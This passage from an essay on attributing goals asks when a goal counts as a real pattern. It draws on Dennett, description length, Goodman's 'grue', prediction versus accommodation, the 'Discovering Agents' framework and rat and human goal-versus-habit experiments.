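The dots don't move, so Dennett turned next to a simple world that changes over time, the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, every cell updates according to how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is; if exactly three are on, it will be on at the next tick; otherwise it will be off. These rules are the whole physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies them patiently can predict everything that will happen.

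Some groups of cells behave like objects. A *glider* is a group of five live cells that regains its shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. In a patch of 32 by 32 cells that is empty apart from one glider, listing the state of every cell takes 1,024 bits, and giving the positions of the five live ones takes 50. Someone who knows what gliders are needs about 14 bits to say where the glider is and which of the sixteen combinations of shape and heading it has. To predict where it will be in 40 ticks, someone using the rules must work out the state of 1,024 cells 40 times, while someone who knows about gliders just moves it ten cells along its diagonal. The quicker prediction assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as an eater, a configuration that can destroy a glider in four ticks.

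Enthusiasts have shown that one could build a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, out of gliders, eaters and similar parts. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a version that could also reproduce itself would take about 10<sup>13</sup> cells, which would make it three kilometres across on a screen with millimetre-wide cells. Dennett imagined such a machine playing chess against itself. Someone who had no idea what it was could predict it by applying the rules to a few trillion cells for a few hundred thousand ticks. Someone who recognized the Turing machine could follow its symbols and states instead. Someone who recognized the chess player could find White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that represents it. A person can make this last prediction in their head, but it will fail if the program plays badly or stray debris breaks the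 machine.

Dennett called the scale of compression here "stupendous", but it is a different kind of compression from the one in the dot frames. The rules and the starting position already completely describe everything the machine will ever do. Knowing that it wants to win would not help anyone reconstruct the starting position, so this knowledge hardly shortens the description, but it does save calculation. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, so it misses the main benefit of treating the machine as a chess player. James Ladyman and Don Ross do consider running time. Their definition, which McAllister (2026) discusses in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, uses "logical depth", which is roughly the time it takes to compute the data from a short program.

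The chess prediction also requires a key that gives the glider stream for each move. Dennett took the key for granted, but with a long enough key one could read a game of chess into the lectern. Its position at noon would mean that a pawn advances, and its position a minute later that a knight does. Millhouse addresses this problem by arguing, according to the Santa Fe Institute, that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real the pattern is likely to be. One of his cautionary examples is a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon. As Geometry Matters explains his view, an interpretation is simpler when the physical states that stand for the same thing resemble one another and differ from those that stand for something else. The Life machine can use the same key for the whole game, but the lectern needs a new entry for every move. Its key is therefore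 as long as the game, like the names in Dennett's footnote.

### The choice of code

The length of a description depends on the language used. Naming a cell took ten bits because the code gave every cell a name of the same length. Another code would give some cells shorter names and others longer ones, and some languages have a single word for a diagonal or a spiral.

The standard reply is a theorem that the shortest descriptions of the same data in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant. Either language can imitate the other by using a translation program, whose length doesn't depend on the data. If the constant is 2,000 bits, it hardly matters for a data set of a hundred million bits. But the whole grid record is only 400 bits long, and the goal description was only 96 bits shorter than the listing and ten bits shorter than the drift description. For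 a data set this small, a change of language could still reverse the result without contradicting the theorem.

It also doesn't prevent someone from choosing a language to suit the conclusion. A critic could design a code in which the digit 0 stands for the 400 bits that the observer recorded. The target "exactly these moves" then takes one bit to describe, and the genuine goal scores far worse.

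Suñé and Martínez mention one answer, which they credit to the philosopher Steve Petersen and the textbook by Li and Vitányi. If the reference computer that runs the programs is small enough, the bias from choosing it will be negligible. A small computer has no room for a built-in record of 400 bits. This rules out the critic's code, but it doesn't settle a comparison between descriptions that differ by only ten bits.

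Another answer is to check whether the code also shortens other records. Suñé and Martínez describe a library of statistics about speech, which would let a program reproduce a recorded conversation from a shorter file. The library would shorten other recordings too, so it is reasonable to have it in place before sending any of them. The critic's code shortens one record and makes all the others a digit longer. He also had to see the moves before writing it, because until then he didn't know which record to put in. An observer who announces his code in advance can't do this.

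A cleverer critic would choose a language whose basic words were all odd, like the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Length alone can't show that such a language is worse than ours.

People don't usually choose the code in which they think about animals and one another. Gładziejewski's account of where it comes from relies on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects its model of the world when the predictions are wrong. On this theory, the brain balances the size of its errors against the complexity of the changes it makes to its model, and he shows that these two quantities correspond closely to the two terms of total description length. Tables, tigers and other people's minds would then be patterns the brain has extracted from its sensory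 data because they compress it well. He assumes that the theory describes what neurons actually do, which some of its supporters deny. He also accepts that evolution and individual learning shape the kinds of model a brain can build, so practical needs still affect which patterns people find.

If Gładziejewski is right, "it wants the cheese" seems short to us because our brains have had a lot of experience with things that want food. That is a good reason to trust this way of talking about mice, but a much weaker reason to trust it about storms or stock markets, where a goal might seem simple to describe only because we already have a word for it.

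### Past data and future behaviour

A very short description of past behavior can still fail to predict future behavior. In the grid example, the goal shortens the description enough to rule out luck as an explanation of the moves already made, but the system could still head for a different cell in the eleventh run. This is one reason to test the goal on new runs.

Dennett connected the two through betting. People who bet on the next item in a series according to a real pattern will do better than chance, as long as they allow for the noise. Nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns that astrologers see, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Betting is a good test of astrology, but it goes beyond his criterion, which requires only that some description of the existing data be shorter than the listing.

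In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) counts a pattern as real if theories that include it are useful, especially if they explain things and predict reliably. This version, which he calls Dennett's Criterion, doesn't involve counting bits. In his example, a full description of the atoms in a sealed box of fluid takes some 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> numbers, but the physics of fluids predicts how the fluid will behave using a few smooth functions for quantities such as density, pressure and temperature. Applied to goals, Wallace's version makes successful prediction part of the definition, whereas Dennett's treats it as something that usually follows.

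McAllister, a philosopher of science, thinks that neither economy nor prediction can separate real patterns from bogus ones. He points out that any data set can be split into any pattern one likes plus a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the same measurements of sea level, including a bulge at the equator due to the earth's rotation and broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, and each leaves a different remainder. He then imagines a real pattern, with a definite cause, that compresses a data set better than a bogus one does. Changing the other causes at work can make the bogus pattern compress the new data better, although the real one is still there, so a pattern's economy depends on the noise around it. He also argues that a prediction fails only relative to some tolerated level of noise, and that any such level is arbitrary.

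He is right that a goal can be present without saving any bits. If a thirsty dog tries to cross a frozen yard in a gale, the wind may predict its path better than the water bowl does. An observer who concluded that the dog didn't want water would be wrong, and should watch it again on a calm day. But McAllister goes further and concludes that every pattern in a data set is evidence of some structure in the world. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that a gerrymandered target is a goal. Something caused each leaf to land where it did, but it doesn't follow that anything was aiming at that arrangement. The two-part count also needs no arbitrary limit on noise, because it includes the bits needed to specify every error. For most patterns picked at random, the pattern and its errors together take more bits than listing the data directly.

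### How rich the data must be

Millhouse is sympathetic to Dennett's project. In the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), an interview about a collection of essays he co-edited, he says information theory can help explain in what sense imperfect models tell us about reality. But he thinks the argument from compression is incomplete. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), he argues that how data scientists actually work complicates Dennett's picture of a high-level model as a compressed record of a system's detailed behaviour. He has also objected that Dennett doesn't explain when a data set is rich enough to support conclusions about what exists.

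Two computer programs can give the same output for every input and still work in quite different ways. If the data contain only inputs and outputs, the shortest model may describe a method that neither program uses. If the data also include how long each calculation took, a different model might be shortest. The choice of model can therefore depend on which data set we use, and the criterion of shortest description doesn't determine which one to rely on.

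Dennett had printed something similar himself. To make a second set of frames, he scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced centres. He then repeatedly dropped a small window onto the frame at random and gave all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like bar code with noise. Someone looking closely can tell the two apart, because some edges fall a dot to the left or right of where the first program would have put them. Dennett thought it could still be rational to ignore the difference and call both patterns bar code.

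That is fine for someone who wants to describe the frames, but not for someone who wants to know how they were made. Likewise, the 200 moves that the observer of the grid recorded can show that "towards this cell" describes them well, but not whether the system has a goal or is only sliding towards a magnet under the cell. To find that out, he would need facts he didn't record, such as what the system does when something blocks its way.

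## Fixing the goal first, then changing the conditions

The observer of the grid chose his cell after he had seen the moves. To find out whether the system is heading there, he has to predict moves that he hasn't seen, and he has to do it without changing the cell. The test has six steps:

1. Observe the system for a while.
2. Choose a target that fits what it did, and the best rival description that leaves out goals.
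3. Freeze both. Write them down, with everything needed to get a prediction out of them, and change nothing afterwards.
4. Choose new conditions in which the two descriptions lead to different predictions.
5. Predict from each description what the system will do there.
6. Run the system and score both sets of predictions.

*Held-out conditions* are situations that played no part in choosing the target. Predictions can be scored in bits as before, so a confident prediction adds few bits if it is right and many if it is wrong. An observer who calls every move equally likely still gets two bits for each move on the grid, so he can't win by being vague.

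In the third step, the observer has to fix the beliefs, or at least the rule he uses to work them out, as well as the target, because a target alone doesn't predict any movement. To predict which way a mouse will turn, we need to know that it wants cheese and where it thinks the cheese is. If the observer doesn't fix the beliefs, he can defend any target against any failed prediction. When the mouse turns away from the cheese, he can say that it believed the cheese was on the other side.

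Sometimes that is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper called a conjecture ad hoc if it was introduced to explain a particular difficulty and couldn't be tested independently. The mouse's false belief is ad hoc in this sense if the only evidence for it is the wrong turn. But suppose the observer notices a draught that carries the smell of cheese round to the wrong side. He can stop the draught and predict that the mouse will now turn the right way. He has then made a new hypothesis that needs its own trial, and he can't count the old one as a success.

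### The eleventh run

After ten runs, the observer of the grid has fixed his choice of goal cell and an error rate of one move in ten. The system now makes an eleventh run of 20 moves from a new starting point, and 18 of the moves take it closer to the cell. Those 18 moves take 1.15 bits each to encode and the other two take 4.32 each, for a total of about 29 bits. He doesn't need another ten bits to name the cell again.

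The gerrymandered target was "exactly these moves", followed by a list of 200, and the list doesn't include the moves of the eleventh run. Someone defending the target could decline to predict those moves and treat all four directions as equally likely. Encoding the run would then take 40 bits, the same as for someone who had never seen the system before.

Or he could extend the list by 20 moves. The first 200 give him no basis for choosing them, so he has to make a new choice among 4<sup>20</sup> possible sequences, about 1.1 trillion, only one of which is entirely right. Suppose he picks a sequence at random and gives each move on it a probability of 85%, with 5% for each of the other three directions. On average he will get five moves right and fifteen wrong, for a loss of about 66 bits. He would have lost only 40 bits by giving all four directions equal probability. If he gives each move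 on his list a probability of 100%, a single wrong move makes his loss infinite.

The target that named a different cell for each run has the same problem, because someone has to supply a cell for the eleventh run. Either list would fit perfectly if its defender could wait until the run ended before extending it, but he would then be choosing the target after the fact again.

### A start from the other side

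If all ten earlier runs had begun below and to the right of the cell, then, as with the drift to the north-east, the rule "step left or up, with one wrong step in ten" would fit them as well as the goal does and be eight bits shorter. After ten runs, the observer would therefore have a slight reason to prefer the rule. What he could learn from an eleventh run would depend on where it began.

| Start of the new run | Frozen cell | "Step left or up" | No prediction |
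|---|---|---|---|
| Below and to the right of the cell | 29 bits | 29 bits | 40 bits |
| Below and to the left | 29 bits | 55 bits | 40 bits |
| Above and to the left | 29 bits | 80 bits | 40 bits |

The two descriptions make the same predictions for a run from the old side, so that run can't be evidence for one over the other. A hundred more runs from there would put both about 1,060 bits ahead of the list target and leave the eight-bit gap between them unchanged.

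From above and to the left, a system that is heading for the cell has to go right and down. The rule gives each of those moves a probability of only 5%, so the 18 moves towards the cell now cost 4.32 bits each, and the two errors are the cheap ones. The total is about 80 bits. This one run puts the goal 51 bits ahead, which means that what the system did was more than 10<sup>15</sup> times as probable given the goal as given the rule. (The middle row assumes that the system goes up and right equally often. The rule is then right about half of its moves.)

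The choice of new conditions therefore matters much more than the amount of new data. Researchers often hold back part of a record and test a description on it. If the observer had chosen his cell from the first eight runs and held back the last two, his predictions would have been genuine, but the rule would have matched every one.

To choose good conditions, he needs a rival hypothesis in mind. Starting the system from the far side of the cell rules out the drift to the left and up, but not a magnet under the cell, which would pull the system in from every side. To test for a magnet, he could put a wall between the system and the cell and see whether the system goes round it. He would also have to check the wording of his own hypothesis, because "Nine moves in ten take it closer to the cell" predicts that the system will push against the wall, just as the magnet hypothesis does. He can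 say he predicted a detour only if the goal he fixed beforehand was something like "gets to the cell by the shortest open route".

### Goodman's "grue"

The list target failed because it gave no prediction for the new run, but some contrived targets do give predictions. Suppose Nelson Goodman's word "grue" switches from green to blue on the first of January 2100. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they disagree about the emeralds that people will dig up in the next century. Nobody would bet on blue emeralds, and Goodman's problem was to say why not.

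An observer can build a target for the grid in the same way, using the original cell for the first ten runs and a cell in the opposite corner from then on. This target fits every run so far and makes a definite prediction about the eleventh. The observer can write it down and fix it in advance as easily as the original cell. If the system heads for the original cell again, this target has failed, but a critic could just as well have put the switch after the eleventh run or the twentieth. However many runs the observer watches, some target with a later switch will fit them all.

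Goodman claimed that if a definition of confirmation puts no limit on which hypotheses are law-like, any body of data will "confirm" any prediction. He only illustrated this with examples, and Becker (1977) supplied the general argument in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*. The claim holds on the grid because, for any 20 moves that might come next, the list of all 220 moves is a target that fits the first 200 and predicts those 20.

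A target fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong, but it can still be contrived. We also need to limit which targets we admit, or run repeated trials, and probably both.

The observer could agree in advance that a target must be one cell, the same for every run. Or he could allow more complicated targets but penalize them for the extra bits needed to describe them. A dated target, which switches from one cell to another at a given run, takes 20 bits to name the two cells and another ten to say at which of the next 1,024 runs the switch comes. A single cell takes only ten bits, so this penalty treats any particular dated target as about a million times less probable at the outset. As before, though, a critic could choose a language in which the dated target has the shorter description. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many successful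 predictions. But this is little help with an unfamiliar system, since nobody has a history of predicting it.

A ban on targets that mention dates would also be too strict. A commuter's target might be the office from Monday to Friday and the park on Saturday. If her neighbour had watched her only on weekdays, "the office until Friday and then the park" would have looked like one of Goodman's invented predicates. The target is legitimate because the switch recurs every week, so he can fix the whole timetable in advance and test it for a month, and because she has a calendar and can tell which day it is. A system that cannot tell its eleventh run from its tenth could hardly start aiming at a different cell on the eleventh.

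Repeated trials expose lists of moves that match a run only by luck. If 1.1 trillion people each fixed a different sequence of 20 moves in advance, one of them would be exactly right about the eleventh run, and anyone who met only that person would be impressed. But that success wouldn't help with the twelfth run, for which the person would have to choose 20 more moves at the same odds. The observer who named the cell uses the same ten bits for every run. Repeated trials can't rule out a target that will switch at some future time, but predictions about the color of emeralds have the same problem.

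### Does it matter when the target was chosen?

Philosophers of science have long argued about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theorist already had the evidence and built the theory to fit it, which they call accommodation. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, calls the view that prediction counts for more "the predictivist thesis" and lists Leibniz, Huygens, Whewell, Peirce, Duhem and Popper among its supporters. Whewell argued that a theory can't correctly predict a surprising result by chance.

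John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes, in 1921, called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other ground for it in what they already know, and that this ground makes it stronger. A mere guess, he thought, gains nothing from coming before the evidence.

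At the other extreme, the philosopher Ronald Giere argued that facts used in building a hypothesis give it no support, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied with the example of an urn of black and white tickets in unknown proportions. Suppose we draw a ticket a thousand times, putting it back each time, and 300 of the draws are black. We conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. We built this hypothesis from the data, yet the data support it very well.

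Howson is right about the urn, and the observer of the grid reasoned the same way when he estimated an error rate of one in ten from the moves he had recorded. His choice of cell is similar. Most sets of 200 moves would not have fitted any of the 1,024 cells well, so the record could easily have ruled out every cell. Giere's argument does apply to the list target, because some list would have fitted whatever the system did.

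Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, explain the difference between these cases by overfitting rather than by the order of events. Overfitting happens when someone fits a hypothesis to the accidents in the data as well as to the regularity. The list target includes the system's 20 wrong moves along with its 180 right ones, though there is no reason to expect the same mistakes in the same places again. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodating data is defective only when the theorist has no guard against overfitting. Counting ten bits against the cell is such a guard, so on their view the observer's cell could be acceptable before the eleventh run.

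But he could only set that penalty because he had a list of 1,024 possible targets. Someone watching an animal has no such list. He can't say how many goals he would have been willing to attribute to it if it had behaved differently, so he can't tell how large a penalty to apply to the one he picked. If he tests that goal in new conditions, he doesn't need to work out the penalty. This is the best reason for fixing the goal first, and it holds even if Keynes was right that the order of hypothesis and evidence has no value in itself.

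Even a model that overfits, matching noisy data exactly, can predict new data well. *What is overfitting* (2021) points out that this is surprising only if you expect simpler models to do better on new data. So an observer shouldn't reject a description just because it reproduces every accident in the record, but should check what it predicts for a new run. The problem with the list target is that it predicts nothing.

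A thought experiment by Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports giving extra weight to successful predictions. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the results of 100 tosses before anyone has thrown the coin, ending with heads, and the first 99 turn out exactly as she wrote. Both now give the same results for all 100 tosses, but most of us would trust only her about the last one. The chance of getting 99 tosses right by luck is about 1 in 6 × 10<sup>29</sup>, so Maher concludes that she probably has a reliable method of predicting the coin.

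This is closer to Keynes's view than it looks. The early date of her theory matters because it is a sign of a good method, and Keynes also thought that the date itself was not what mattered. The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose a naturalist works out from a mouse's needs where it will go when someone moves the cat, and she is repeatedly right. Her success supports both her attribution of a goal to this mouse and her method of attributing goals, so we have some reason to believe her about the next animal. An observer who always waits until the mouse has moved gives us no such reason, even when he happens to name the right goal.

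### Changing what the actions do

Moving the starting point on the grid changes the system's situation but not what its moves do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead considers changes to what a system's actions do, and defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its way of behaving if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

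In one worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy. Three times in four it ends up on the side it stepped towards, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 70%. If it steps left, it gets the cheese 30% of the time. The experimenter can then change the ice, the cheese or both.

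| Ends up on the side it steps towards | Cheese on the right | Gets cheese by stepping right | Gets cheese by stepping left | Better step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

In the first row, a mouse that always steps right will look as if it wants the cheese, but in the second row it won't. The third row is a harder test because the cheese is still usually on the right, but the ice is now so bad that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. A mouse that steps towards where the cheese usually is will keep stepping right, while one that is trying to get the cheese will learn to step left and slide into it. In the last row the two changes cancel out, so an experimenter who made both at once might wrongly conclude that the mouse had ignored both.

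The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest putting it back on the ice many times under the new conditions and recording what it does once it has stopped learning. If the experimenter changes the ice for only one run, the mouse cannot know, so its behaviour on that run is not evidence of what it would do if it knew.

The same method can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on the right. The experimenter gives it cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's steps have no effect on where it ends up. A mouse that was moving to get the cheese should then stop responding to where the cheese is. If it still responds, it must be doing so for some other reason.

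This method improves on choosing a target and seeing whether it fits, because the experimenter finds the target by looking at which changes the mouse responds to. It also works where counting bits doesn't, since the choice between left and right takes one bit to state and no goal can make that shorter. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to the compression test from *Agents and Devices*. They add that the test uses only what a system actually does, and so might count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

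The experimenter still has to decide which variables to include. If she leaves the cheese out of her model and records only the mouse's position, the method will identify its position as what it values. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on this choice. Their proof that the method gives the right answer also requires that every agent always does the best thing available to it, and that the experimenter can set each relationship in the model however she likes. Without these assumptions, the method can find decisions where there are none. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also object that someone has to label by hand which variables are events and which are the mechanisms behind them, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, when a real mouse that learns to step left on most days, but not all, should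 get one in between.

The definition also gives an odd result for thermostats. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat programs trained by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error with rewards, in the same way. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the finished program, which no longer learns, generally doesn't.

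They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But the answer then depends on what we count as part of the system and how long we give it to adapt. A moth that circles a lamp all night may never learn to avoid it, though its descendants might after enough generations among lamps. The observer should therefore fix the system's boundary and the time it has to adapt when he fixes the goal. Otherwise, he can change either one later to get the verdict he wants.

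## How animal experiments test for a goal

Psychologists were running such tests on real animals four decades before Kenton and colleagues described their imaginary mouse on the ice. The usual subject is a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets. If the rat presses in order to get the food, psychologists call the action *goal-directed*. But the pressing could also be a *habit*. Each pellet that followed a press may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it, until seeing the lever is enough to trigger the movement. A rat with such a habit needn't expect or want food when it presses.

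Both accounts predict that the rat will keep pressing as long as the pellets keep coming. Watching it for longer wouldn't help us choose between them, just as more runs from the old side of the grid couldn't distinguish the goal cell from a drift. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson published a solution in 1981. They made the food repulsive to the rats and then let them go back to the lever.

### Spoiling the food

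This method is called *outcome devaluation*. As de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, it has three stages:

1. The rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive. Adams and Dickinson let rats eat the pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. Others let the rat eat its fill of the food just before the test.
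3. The rat goes back to the lever. Pressing now produces nothing, and the experimenter counts the presses.

A second group of rats also gets the pellets and the illness, but at different times, so they still want the pellets. Without this group, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the first group pressed less because they no longer wanted the pellets or because the illness had made them sluggish.

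The second stage has to happen away from the lever because a rat that fell ill while pressing might come to dislike the lever itself, and that would weaken a habit too. The experimenter withholds food in the third stage for a similar reason. If the lever still delivered pellets, a rat pressing out of habit would get something it disliked and press less from then on, so the rat's pressing would decline whether it had a goal or a habit.

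At the start of the test, pressing the lever has never brought the rat a pellet it didn't want. At most, the rat has learned in one place that pressing brings pellets and in another that the pellets make it ill. A rat that presses to get the pellets can combine these facts, so the goal account predicts it will press less than the rats in the other group. The link between the lever and the movement hasn't changed, so the habit account predicts no difference.

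After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food, so in these held-out conditions the goal predicts better than the habit does.

An experimenter can also compare each animal with itself. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of Ensure, a nutritional drink. Before one test they could drink that flavour for 45 minutes, and before another they could drink a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one. They had drunk about the same amount both times, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

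### The effect of practice

Adams reported in 1982 that the result depends on how long the rats have trained. After extensive training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that the brain has a goal-directed system and a habit system, and that repetition gradually shifts control of the action from the first to the second. De Wit and colleagues cite experiments on rats with brain damage as support for this division.

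The test therefore assesses one action at one stage of training, whereas Dennett defined an intentional system by its behaviour as a whole. A rat that presses a lever out of habit may still be looking for water in order to drink it. The result is also a matter of degree, because the experimenter counts presses, and the count can stay the same, fall partway or drop to zero.

Behavior doesn't always shift steadily from goal to habit with practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi and colleagues (2017) trained 11 rats for two days, another 11 for eight days and ten for sixteen. Each rat then had an hour to eat either ordinary chow or the food it had been working for, followed by three minutes at a lever that delivered nothing. Only the eight-day group was sensitive to the change in the food's value. The two-day rats can hardly have had an ingrained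 habit, so a failed test isn't enough to establish one.

Other rats pass the test after a great deal of practice. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still pressed less for alcohol when they had just had some, after 50 training sessions and again after at least 100. Some rats became more sensitive to devaluation between the two tests and others less. The contrast may be due to how the rats earned their rewards. The alcohol rats earned theirs by the number of presses, while those of Iguchi and colleagues were rewarded for a press after a varying interval that averaged a minute. On the interval schedule, pressing faster earns hardly anything extra, so a rat that already presses steadily gets little evidence that its presses matter. De Wit and colleagues note that interval schedules make rats less sensitive to devaluation. They also report that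 rats given a choice of actions during training stay goal-directed even after a lot of training.

### Breaking the link between pressing and food

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food. *Contingency degradation* leaves the food alone and changes what pressing does. Suppose that a rat gets a pellet in half of the minutes in which it presses and in none of the minutes in which it doesn't. Pressing raises its chance of food by 50 percentage points:

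P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

The experimenter now drops free pellets into the box in half of the minutes in which the rat doesn't press. A pellet becomes as likely without a press as with one, so a rat that presses only to get food no longer has a reason to press. But a pellet still follows a press as often as before, so the experience that built the habit continues, and the habit account predicts that the rat will keep pressing.

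Free pellets might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up. To check this, the experimenter can train the rat on two levers that deliver different foods and then make only one of the foods free. A rat that knows what each lever does should mostly stop pressing the lever whose food is now free.

In a harsher version, which psychologists call an omission schedule, the action prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) define contingency degradation this way in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

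### Belief and desire as separate requirements

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used these methods to decide when an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires. Dennett and the ethologist Donald Griffin had encouraged researchers of animal behaviour to use the language of belief and desire more, and Heyes had examined their arguments in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language Within Comparative Psychology* (1987). In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Heyes and Dickinson required experimental evidence that the action depends on both a belief that it brings about a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. Experimenters test for the desire by devaluing the outcome, and for the belief by changing what the action does.

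An animal can appear to want something without having any belief about how to get it. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) illustrate this in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* with a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because food had always followed the signal. The experimenters then withheld food whenever the pigeon pecked. At first it pecked on every trial and got nothing, and gradually it stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

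Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff argued that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food gets it. Chicks that kept approaching a food bowl, even though approaching lost them food, were still fed about 30% of the time, and that might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied that the timing of the pigeon's pecking doesn't fit this explanation. The pecking recovered after trials in which the pigeon had got food by not pecking, which is when a bird trying to get food should have held back. We would expect this cycle if a signal of food simply draws pecks.

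In the wild, food doesn't usually disappear when a bird pecks at it, so a pigeon that is merely drawn to signs of food will look as if it pecks to get food. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that an observer can separate the two explanations only where actions have unnatural effects. They also wanted a way to reject explanations in terms of beliefs and desires, because they thought people would otherwise extend such explanations to sunflowers turning towards the light.

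A failed test doesn't by itself show that an animal lacks a desire. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that had learned, while hungry, to work for sugar solution. Earlier experiments by Dickinson and Dawson had found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed their behaviour, provided that they had previously consumed the solution, and food pellets, while thirsty. Apparently they had to learn what the solution was worth to them when thirsty. Someone who expected thirst to make the rats want the solution more, and saw no change in their behaviour, might wrongly conclude that they had no desire for it.

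The explanation that the rats hadn't yet learned what sugar water is like when they are thirsty led to a new prediction, and giving them that experience confirmed it. Without that prediction, the explanation could have been what Popper called an ad hoc excuse. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that no single experiment is decisive, since a failure can mean either that the behaviour isn't based on beliefs and desires or that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

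### Trying to produce habits in people

By 2018, one experiment had found the effect of long training in people. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 16 people for one day and 15 for three days to press keys for two snacks, then fed each person one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days did not. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect.

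| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a shock to either wrist | 2 or 33 trials per signal | Disconnecting one wrist's electrodes |
| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise in either ear | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Removing one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Coins worth points | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Announcing that some coins now cost points |
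| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Eating one snack until sated |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Eating one snack until sated |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In Experiment 1A, for example, their responses fell by 74% on the side that could no longer give a shock and by 2% on the other. More practice didn't reliably make people less sensitive to the loss of value. Experiment 1B came closest to showing an effect of practice, but there the people with the most practice were no less sensitive than those with the least.

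In Experiment 3A, which copied Tricomi's procedure closely, people with one day's training increased their pressing by 0.42 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and reduced it by 0.24 for the other, a gap of 0.66. After three days the gap was slightly larger, at 0.84, whereas the habit account predicted that it would shrink. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable on a model in which practice made no difference to the effect of devaluation as on one in which it did. This is moderate evidence that practice made no difference, at least in this amount. A diary study cited in the paper found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit.

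De Wit and colleagues also point out that the test defines goals and habits in terms of each other, so when someone keeps pressing for an unwanted snack, the number of presses doesn't show whether they have a strong habit or weak control over their actions. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* divides the failures of control. A person may not know what an action does, may misjudge the value of its outcome, or may know both and fail to combine them.

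Two other teams repeated Tricomi's experiment, one at several sites and the other in a brain scanner, as in the original. Neither found an effect of extra training. But when they sorted the participants by behaviour, they found that most had not reduced their pressing for the devalued snack even after a single day of training. Both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training adds little.

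In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. They knew nobody would make them eat what they earned, so they could have been saving it for later. They might also have thought a higher total counted as better performance, or pressed out of boredom. In each case, pressing would be goal-directed, but towards a goal the experimenters hadn't devalued.

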